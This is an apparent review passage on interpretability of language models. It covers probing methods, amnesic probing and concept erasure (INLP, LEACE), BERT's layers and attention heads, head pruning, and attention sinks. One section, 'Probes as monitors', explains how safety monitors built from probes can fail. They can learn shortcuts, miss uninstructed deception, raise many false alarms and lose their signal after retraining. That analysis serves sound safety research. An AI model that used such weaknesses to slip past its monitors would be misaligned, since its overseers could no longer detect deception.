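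The new measure also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second set of experiments, probes identified parts of speech with 97.8 per cent accuracy from ELMo's first recurrent layer and 95.7 per cent from a random one, but the random layer's online code was about 50 per cent longer. The method is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an online code in which the probe is updated in batches of ten examples.

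### What is left to measure?

While Voita and Titov were counting effort, another group argued that researchers should stop restricting their probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, began from the common description of probing as finding out how much information a hidden state holds about a property. Information theory has an exact definition of that quantity, the mutual information between the property *T* and the hidden states *R*:

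*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is our uncertainty about the property before we see the hidden state, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains afterwards. We can't compute *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is always at least as high. Subtracting that cross-entropy from *H*(*T*) therefore gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view we should use the best probe available, however complex.

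Pimentel and colleagues also argued against rewarding probes for being bad at memorisation. Learning a language involves memorising a great many words, and the ideal solution to a control task is just a table of words and tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later reported a related problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but a different test suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe.

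But the information-theoretic definition has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence *S* and can't add information about the property along the way (a theorem called the data-processing inequality), so

*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*))

Now suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states, which is very likely. Then the sentence can in principle be recovered from its hidden states, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. We can therefore conclude without any experiment that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that gave every sentence its own hidden states, which fits what Zhang and Bowman saw when their probe had plenty of data.

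We would thus learn only about English from a perfect probe, not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the interesting question is how easy the information is to extract, but left "easy" for others to define. Description length seems a good candidate, since it is shorter when a probe finds the pattern quickly. It depends on the kind of probe that Alice and Bob agree to use, but any definition of "easy" probably has to be relative to a kind of probe.

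They also compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, in experiments on eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT added information in only five languages, and the gain was never more than 9 per cent of the total uncertainty about the tags. For grammatical relations, it added information in all eleven, with a maximum gain of 12 per cent, in English. Some of the part-of-speech estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true values and must come from training imperfect probes on limited data. Still, the small gains suggest that parts of speech were a poor choice for so many probing studies. Most words are not very ambiguous, so a probe can do well without context.

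### Information the task never needed

These arguments all concern what information a probe can extract. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) examined whether the network needs that information. Belinkov had earlier used probes to find parts of speech in translation systems, and was now testing how such findings should be interpreted.

They trained recurrent networks, and a simpler model that adds up word vectors, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one experiment, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained a second set of models on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both sets for the tense of new sentences.

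In one typical comparison, the probe scored 82.8 per cent on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9 per cent on the other, where guessing would have scored 50. Results for whether the subject or object was singular or plural were similar. The second network could have used tense, but the comparison can't show whether it did. Tense was of no use to the first network, because all its training pairs were in the past tense, yet the probe could still detect it there.

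Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, probing accuracy for tense in the same kind of network dropped from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. So a probing score may largely reflect a network's initial word vectors rather than what it learned from its task. Even with random vectors, probing accuracy was nearly the same whether or not tense varied in the training data.

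An artificial task showed this more clearly. Networks had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at a random position in half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance. They did worse on smaller networks, perhaps because those networks retained less irrelevant information.

Ravichander and colleagues tested no transformers, but one clear case is enough to show that a model may not use the information a probe finds. They suggested that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, but this holds only if the probe is strong enough to find the property when it is there. Sparse autoencoders have the same limit, since Mueller and colleagues class them as correlational too, though researchers using them don't have to choose the property in advance.

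### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing that property from the hidden states should change its output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT, using iterative null-space projection (INLP) to remove properties. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had introduced INLP mainly to reduce gender bias.

Leaving aside a constant, a linear probe's score *w* · *h* depends only on how far the hidden state *h* extends in the direction of *w*. We can subtract that part:

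*Ph* = *h* − (*w* · *h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Every hidden state now scores zero, so the probe can't distinguish them. The vectors that score zero make up the null space of *w*, which gives the method its name. In the small example from the previous section, training gave *w* = (2, −0.5), with "keys" at (1.5, 0.5) and "cabinet" at (−0.5, 1). The projection moves both words to (0.21, 0.82), which removes the difference between singular and plural.

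Removing one direction from real hidden states usually leaves others that a new probe can use to predict the property. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected states, removes its direction, and repeats this until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. For a property with many labels, each round removes one direction per label.

Elazar and colleagues applied this method to the hidden states after BERT's last layer and passed the result to the output layer, which predicts the word. In their first experiment, BERT could see all the words, including the one it had to predict, so it got about 94 per cent right before they removed any directions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

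| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
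| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases quite well, but removing this information did no harm, so BERT wasn't using it, at least at this point in the network. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage caused by removing the property, although six is a small sample for a correlation.

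The kinds of error are better evidence that BERT uses part of speech than the overall drop in accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT and removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent for determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent for nouns. In sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect this if the output layer relied on part of speech to determine when a small grammatical word was needed.

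They also erased properties from earlier layers. When the words were masked, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, though probes could read it accurately only near the end of the network. So a probe may work best at a different layer from the one where the information matters most.

The table shows one of the method's weaknesses. Removing grammatical relations took away nearly all of the 768 dimensions of a hidden state in this version of BERT, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the output layer and retrained it. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for five properties but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so the projection had removed other information as well.

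INLP also removes only what a linear probe can find. In Ravfogel and colleagues' test, a linear classifier at first separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent. The remaining nonlinear information matters little if the next step is a linear output layer, which can't use it, but it matters more in the middle of BERT, where later layers can restore what the projection took out. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. *Shielded Representations* (2023) targets nonlinear information by replacing the linear probes with neural networks and using their gradients to decide what to remove.

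### Erasing less

Much of INLP's unintended damage was avoidable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the average vectors of two groups, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. The small example above also needed only one step because *w* was exactly the difference between the two words' vectors.

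*LEACE* (2023) proves that averages are enough, because linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. The "if" part has a short proof. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for the class average. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss over the class can't be lower than the loss at that average score. So if all classes have the same average, the classifier can do no better than giving every input the same score.

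The paper then derives the smallest change to the hidden states that makes the averages equal:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *A*⁺*PA*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the overall average. The matrix *A* rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and *A*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the linear information about the property and as little else as possible. To stop later layers from restoring the property, the same paper applies this edit at every layer in turn.

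In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table gives word prediction accuracy after each removal, compared with 94.1 per cent before.

| Method | Grammatical relation | 45 part-of-speech tags | 12 part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
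| Same number of random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Same number of random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Same number of random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal and so failed the control. The number of directions probably explains this. INLP used 779 projections for grammatical relations and 765 for the 45 tags, and removing that many random directions leaves little or nothing of a 768-dimensional vector. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and both passed the control every time.

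The original conclusion that BERT uses these properties still holds, but the effect is much smaller than first reported. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 87 points in the original study, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. All three methods reduced a linear probe to roughly chance accuracy, so most of the 87-point drop must have come from removing other information.

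*LEACE* adopts and extends Ravfogel's definition of a property "guarded" against a class of predictors, and makes it central to the method. Knowledge of the improvement has spread slowly, however. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cited INLP without mentioning either of the better methods.

Even a perfect linear erasure can leave information behind in parts of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that a classifier might fail to detect gender across a whole set of biographies but succeed among the nurses alone. This can happen if women's vectors lie to one side of men's among nurses and to the other side among surgeons, so that the overall averages for women and men match. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines this problem in LEACE, which removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property, chosen from the data as a whole. The paper contrasts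 this with a requirement that applies within each group of the task.

Removing a property also puts the model in an unusual state, since English has no words without a part of speech. A researcher can instead change the property's value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes information about relative clauses and measures the effect on subject–verb agreement. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had done something similar in 2018, when they used the gradient of an agreement probe to adjust a language model's hidden states and improved its predictions. Causal mediation analysis follows the same logic but intervenes on particular components, such as neurons and attention heads.

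### Probes as monitors

AI safety researchers have another use for probes, which is monitoring models as they run. Barez and colleagues list monitoring among the ways interpretability might make AI systems safer. A monitoring probe would read a model's hidden states and raise an alarm if they indicated, for example, a false statement, an attempt to deceive or a harmful request.

A probe used as a monitor doesn't have to find information that the model uses. A direction in the hidden states that reliably accompanies harmful requests can serve as a warning even if it has no effect on the model's answer. Ravichander and colleagues' networks stored tense even though it served no purpose, and a probe could still have sorted sentences by tense. Amnesic probing would be the wrong test for a monitor, because a property can be detectable even if removing it doesn't change the model's behavior.

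The older worries about shortcuts do apply when a probe is used as a monitor, and they become practical problems. A probe trained on requests for help with explosives may learn to recognise chemistry vocabulary, then flag a student's homework and miss a request about computer viruses. Testing it on more examples of the same kind would not reveal this. Conneau and colleagues kept the target verbs and nouns in their test sentences out of the training set for much the same reason. A monitor needs an equivalent test with new topics, new wording and preferably new kinds of harm.

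Probing for deception raises a further difficulty because the training examples need correct labels. Researchers can easily instruct a model to lie and record its hidden states, but a probe trained on those states may detect the instruction, the topic or the role-playing instead of the deception. It could score almost perfectly on instructed lies and still fail when a model deceives without being instructed to. The control used for Llama and Qwen suggests a partial remedy in which researchers compare honest and deceptive answers that match in every other respect they can think of.

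The usual scores can also overstate how well a monitor would work in deployment. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million requests the probe would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. AUROC does not reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how rare harmful requests are. Such a probe might still be useful for deciding which conversations a slower, more accurate system should check.

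Whether the model uses the information may matter again if the model changes. Further training could weaken or move a direction that the model does not use, and the monitor would then stop working while the model behaved as before. Losing a direction that the model depends on would be more likely to have a visible effect, though training could still replace it with another. Evidence of use is therefore worth having even for a monitor, provided that someone also keeps testing the monitor on new data.

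## What did BERTology find in layers and attention heads?

BERTology researchers found that probes recover grammatical information best from BERT's lower and middle layers, and that some attention heads track particular grammatical relations. They also found that they could remove many of the heads with little effect on BERT's performance. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of the model and concluded that researchers still had "more questions than answers" about how it works.

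### An NLP pipeline inside BERT?

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually worked as a pipeline of programs, each using the output of those before it. One program labelled each word's part of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and linked expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for the same order in BERT's layers.

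Their method, edge probing, puts many tasks into one format. The probe receives only the hidden states of one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. Given those for "keys" and "are" from the cabinet sentence, for example, it might predict that the first is the subject of the second. Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence has to come from BERT, whose weights stay frozen.

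To compare layers, Tenney and colleagues gave each probe a weighted mixture of all of them:

*hᵢ* = *γ* Σₗ *sₗ* *hᵢ,ₗ*

Here *hᵢ,ₗ* is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*, and layer 0 is the token's vector before any context. The scalar mixing weights *sₗ* are positive and add up to 1, while *γ* adjusts the overall scale. Each task has its own weights, which training adjusts along with the rest of the probe. The "centre of gravity" is the average layer under these weights:

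centre of gravity = Σₗ *l* · *sₗ*

With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on layers 0 to 3, the centre of gravity is 2.0. A higher value suggests that the useful information lies in higher layers. But very different sets of weights can have the same centre of gravity. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers plus layer 0, equal weights on every layer give a value of 12, the same as putting all the weight on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far each set of weights was from uniform.

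They also used a measure that didn't depend on the mixing weights. They trained one probe on layer 0 alone, one on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. Suppose the score is 80 at layer 0 and rises to 88, 90 and 91 with the next three layers. The gains are 8, 2 and 1, so the average layer, weighted by gain, is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 11, or about 1.4. This "expected layer" is roughly where the probe first gets an example right, excluding the examples it already got right without context.

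On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT gave the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Names fit this order less clearly, because the probe could classify many of them after layer 1 but kept improving slowly through the higher layers. For two further tasks about meaning, the mixing weights were close to uniform, so they did not tie either task to particular layers.

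The two measures agreed much more on the order of the tasks than on the layers where they were located. In BERT-large, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts, because a probe can guess many labels from simple statistics. In one set of sentences, 89 per cent of part-of-speech predictions were already correct at layer 0.

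The order is also an average over many sentences, so individual sentences can differ. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a place. After identifying it as the thing being "smoked", they reclassified it as an organisation, the sports team. A traditional pipeline would have classified the name first and been unable to revise it.

### How well the order has held up

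Rogers and colleagues found wide agreement that syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. Hewitt and Manning recovered trees best from layers 6 to 9 of the 12-layer model, and Yoav Goldberg's tests of subject–verb agreement pointed to layers 8 and 9. Findings on simpler properties were less consistent. Nelson Liu and colleagues found that part-of-speech tagging also worked best in the middle layers, which doesn't fit a pipeline in which tagging comes first. The studies used different tasks and may also have measured different things, since a probe can get most words right at layer 2 and still do slightly better at layer 6.

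The tasks also need different amounts of context. A part-of-speech probe often needs only the word and its neighbours, whereas a coreference probe may have to link mentions of the same person that are far apart. Any network that gathers context gradually would probably make the short-range tasks solvable first, even if it worked nothing like a pipeline. Amnesic probing gives another reason for caution, because removing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage at layers other than those where probes recovered it most accurately.

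*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, on four tasks. But the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model, and a closer look at part-of-speech tagging cast doubt on the neat sequence. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) compares 56 studies that reported which layers gave the best results when probed for syntax. It favours a gradual, overlapping change from layer to layer over a pipeline of separate modules.

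*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the closest to a modern repetition of this work. It probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share). In English, linear probes identified inflection with about 90 to 100 per cent accuracy in every layer. Accuracy on lexemes started at 80 to 100 per cent and fell in later layers, most steeply in BERT and similar models.

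So grammatical information that appears early in these models can remain after later layers have used it. Li and Subramani did not test parsing, semantic roles or coreference, so their results don't show whether the whole sequence holds in current models. Their lexeme result also needs care, because selectivity for lexemes was close to zero when they used Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. I think this is partly because a word's form almost determines its lexeme, which makes the real task itself close to a control task. There are also far more lexemes than inflections, which makes lexemes harder to predict at any layer.

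### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Attention heads seemed easier to interpret than hidden states because the words a head gives weight to are visible. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether heads link grammatically related words. They treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word it attended to most, and they compared these predictions with the human parses in the Penn Treebank.

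Many related words are close together in English, so a head that always attended to the next word would often be right by chance. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best rule of the form "choose the word *n* places away".

| Relation | Attention runs from → to | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" → "keys" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | "door" → "opened" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
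| Passive auxiliary | "was" → "opened" | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Object of a preposition | "to" → "cabinet" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | "cabinet" → "door" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | "keys" → "are" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | any word → the word it depends on | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Picking the best of 144 heads tends to produce a small lead by luck, so the 0.2-point lead for nouns modifying nouns is not meaningful, but luck can't plausibly explain the 47-point lead for direct objects. Still, no single head was much good at syntax in general, and the result for subjects, the relation that matters for agreement, was fairly weak.

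Some of these heads could not exist in a GPT-style model, which blocks attention to later words. For example, a head could not attend from "the" to "keys", which comes after it. A head could still attend from a direct object to its verb, since the verb usually comes first in English.

One head also did surprisingly well at coreference, linking a mention to a correct earlier mention 65 per cent of the time. Choosing an earlier mention with the same main word was right 52 per cent of the time, and a simple rule-based system was right 69 per cent of the time.

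To measure what the heads knew between them, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights themselves:

*p*(*i* | *j*) ∝ exp(Σₖ (*wₖ* *αₖ,ᵢⱼ* + *uₖ* *αₖ,ⱼᵢ*))

This is the probability that word *j* depends on word *i*. The sum runs over all heads *k*, *αₖ,ᵢⱼ* is head *k*'s attention from word *i* to word *j*, and training sets only the weights *wₖ* and *uₖ*. The probe found the right word 61 per cent of the time. When the weights could vary with the two words involved, accuracy rose to 77 per cent. The same probe scored 30 per cent with attention from a BERT whose layers were untrained, and a small network given only the words and the distance between them scored 58 per cent. Untrained attention therefore gave the probe little useful information, unlike the untrained recurrent networks in earlier probing studies.

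Most heads had no such obvious speciality. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, examined versions of BERT fine-tuned (trained further) for particular tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. They sorted the attention maps into five types:

- *vertical*, where every word attends to the same few tokens, mainly the special markers that BERT adds to its input
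- *diagonal*, where each word attends to the previous or next one
- a mixture of vertical and diagonal
- *block*, where words attend within their own sentence when the input has two
- *heterogeneous*, which covers everything else

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained a network of the kind used for images to label the rest. Depending on the task, 32 to 61 per cent of maps were heterogeneous. They treated this as an upper limit on the share of heads that might capture interesting linguistic structure, since the other types mostly reflect attention to adjacent tokens and special markers.

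### Why remove heads?

Starting in 2019, NLP researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, though Clark and colleagues claimed only to show what BERT had learned. To find out whether a model relies on a head, we have to change the head and see whether the output changes.

An attention map doesn't show how much each token affects a model's output. A head multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight and adds up the results. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. The first token's weight on the map is nine times as large, but its contribution is less than half as large. Even a large contribution may make no difference if later layers don't use it or other heads supply the same information.

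Kovaleva and colleagues found that two of BERT's 144 heads tended to link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". The heads seemed to encode a little semantic knowledge, but disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any task the researchers tested, so the fine-tuned models evidently did not rely on it for those tasks.

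Disabling some other heads improved performance. The best single removal raised scores by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task, and disabling the whole first layer added 3.2 points on one task. Some of this improvement must be luck, since the researchers picked the best result from many attempts. But on two tasks, disabling a head at random raised the score on average, which selection can't explain.

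### How many heads does a transformer need?

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads by setting their output to zero. They tested a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and an English–French translation transformer. When they removed the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder one at a time, only 8 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it.

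They then removed all but the best head from a single layer. BERT's accuracy did not fall significantly, whichever layer they chose. Most layers of the translation model also needed only one head, but leaving one head in the last layer that connects the decoder to the source sentence lowered the BLEU score by 13.6 points, from about 36. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

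Heads that are dispensable one at a time may not be dispensable together. If two heads copy the same information, the model can lose either one without harm, but not both. To remove many heads across the network, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how sensitive the model's loss *L* was to a switch *ξ* on each head's output:

importance of head *k* = average of |∂*L* / ∂*ξₖ*|

About 20 per cent of the heads in the translation model and 40 per cent in BERT could be removed, starting with the least important, with no noticeable harm. Removing more caused performance to drop sharply.

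In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) began by working out what the most influential heads did in translation models with 48 encoder heads. Some almost always attended to the next or previous word. Others followed a grammatical relation, such as from a verb to its object, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

They then multiplied each head's output by a gate *gₖ* and trained the model to close as many gates as it could afford to. A count of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, so ordinary training can't reduce it gradually. Voita and colleagues got round this by making the gates random during training and penalising the expected number left open:

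*L* = *L*(translation) + *λ* Σₖ (1 − *P*(*gₖ* = 0))

A larger *λ* closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could delete the heads with closed gates.

The researchers removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model trained on a standard research dataset, and its BLEU score fell by 0.15. When they removed 44 from a model trained on film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, the score fell by 0.25. The heads with recognisable functions were removed last. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered every function the researchers had identified.

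Voita and colleagues could remove almost 80 per cent of heads, whereas Michel and colleagues had to stop at 20 per cent. This is partly because the larger figure covers only the encoder, where Voita and colleagues found heads most dispensable. But they also removed 86 of the 144 heads in the whole model with a loss of about 0.25 BLEU. The more important difference is probably that they continued to train their model during pruning, so the remaining heads could take over the functions of those removed. They observed that heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too.

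Removing a head from a finished model tests whether that model depends on it, while pruning with further training tests whether a model could learn to do without it. Models trained from scratch with Voita and colleagues' reduced set of heads translated worse than the pruned models, so extra heads seem to be useful for learning even when the finished model can do without them.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers one theoretical account of the surplus heads. In its simplified setting, a model with *H* heads and *F* hidden features to detect can lose about *H* − *F* heads without much harm, which leaves roughly one head for each feature.

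Rogers and colleagues were cautious about what pruning had shown. Sai Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT and found that the surviving heads were not especially likely to have interpretable patterns, which seems to contradict the translation results, but the models and methods differed too much to settle the question. Rogers and colleagues also pointed out that removing a head assumes that knowledge is stored in particular heads, when it may be spread across the network. Pruning therefore provides causal evidence about a component's contribution, but it doesn't show what information the component carried.

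The pruning methods came mostly from outside NLP. Michel and colleagues noted that their importance score was equivalent to one from earlier research on shrinking neural networks. Voita and colleagues adapted their gates from a method for pruning individual weights. They ranked heads by influence using layer-wise relevance propagation, which its inventors had designed to show which pixels affect an image classifier. NLP researchers added the attention head as the unit of study, along with grammatical tests of what each head did.

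The newer community knew at least some of this work. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a major paper of the circuits programme, lists both Clark and colleagues and Voita and colleagues in its bibliography, though this alone doesn't show how much the earlier papers influenced it. By 2025 the distinction between the communities had blurred so much that *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) credits Clark's discovery of specialised heads to "mechanistic interpretability".

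### The neuron that changed its meaning

Some researchers looked for meaning in single neurons, the individual numbers that make up a hidden state. A common method is to run many sentences through the model, collect those that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), citing earlier successes with the method on image networks as their motivation.

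The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences beginning with a date. The top examples from novels described people taking out or handing over objects. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron, but that explanation would have depended on the collection.

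To see how common this was, the researchers examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two people judged each set, and the figures below count only cases where both saw a pattern.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction in the hidden states | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

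Random directions produced patterns as often as real neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. Across four text collections, a single neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in a given direction have different topics in each collection. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, as some found patterns much more readily than others.

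They did find some directions with a consistent meaning. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, where chance would give 1.7 per cent. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would give, but most of the apparent meanings depended on the kind of text.

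They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets. This advice applies equally to any method that labels a component based on the examples that activate it most strongly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites the BERT paper and reuses the phrase "interpretability illusion" in its subtitle for a different problem, one that affects activation patching.

### From separator tokens to attention sinks

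Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to separator tokens, which follow each piece of text in the input. A typical passage of 128 tokens had two separators, so an even spread would have given them 1/64 of the attention.

Clark and colleagues thought that a head attends to a separator when its usual function does not apply. They called this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. For example, in the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. They also measured how much small changes in attention to separators would affect BERT's loss, and found very little effect from layer 5 upwards, where this attention became heavy. Another possible explanation was that the separators collected a summary of the passage for other heads to use. Attention from the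 separators should then have spread widely over the passage, but over 90 per cent of it went to the separators themselves.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head can't give every token a weight of zero. But it can add almost nothing to the hidden state by putting nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues found evidence for this in 2020. When they took the length of the value vectors into account, the special tokens mattered less than their attention weights suggested.

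Many BERT studies had left out the special tokens. Rogers and colleagues questioned this practice, since attention to those tokens might matter for how the model works. They also noted that if attention to separators is a no-op, then fine-tuning, which increases that attention, would oddly be teaching BERT largely what to ignore.

The same behaviour later appeared in large language models as an engineering problem. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to make models process very long texts without storing keys and values for every earlier token. When they took the obvious approach of keeping only the most recent ones, Llama 2 13B's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose sharply as soon as the first few tokens were dropped from memory.

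| What the model kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the position of these tokens mattered more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues named them "attention sinks" and gave the same basic explanation as Clark and colleagues, that softmax forces a head to put unneeded attention somewhere. Early tokens suit this role in a GPT-style model because every later token can attend to them. Removing them shifts their attention weight to the remaining tokens, and heads that were adding almost nothing start adding unwanted information. Xiao and colleagues also trained small models with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, and these models needed only that token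 to remain stable.

Later work has helped explain the mechanism. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single head had to output nothing for marked tokens and copy the others. Heads that developed a sink learned a value vector close to zero for it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the heads that sent most attention to the first token, one at a time, had very little effect on a general-knowledge test, particularly in deeper layers. This connects two findings from 2019, because at least some of the heads that a model can do without are inactive most of the time.

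*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested the no-op idea as part of a survey of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B. At the layers tested, spreading a head's attention to the sink evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than switching the head off. We would expect this if attending to the sink had been keeping the head inactive. The result also raises a doubt about the experiments in which Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by making it attend equally to every token. If the head was usually idle, this may have added noise as well as removing a function.

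When Xiao and colleagues introduce attention sinks, they give no evidence that the idea came from the BERT papers. They credit a similar observation in work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and do not mention Clark and colleagues there. The idea might still have reached them secondhand.

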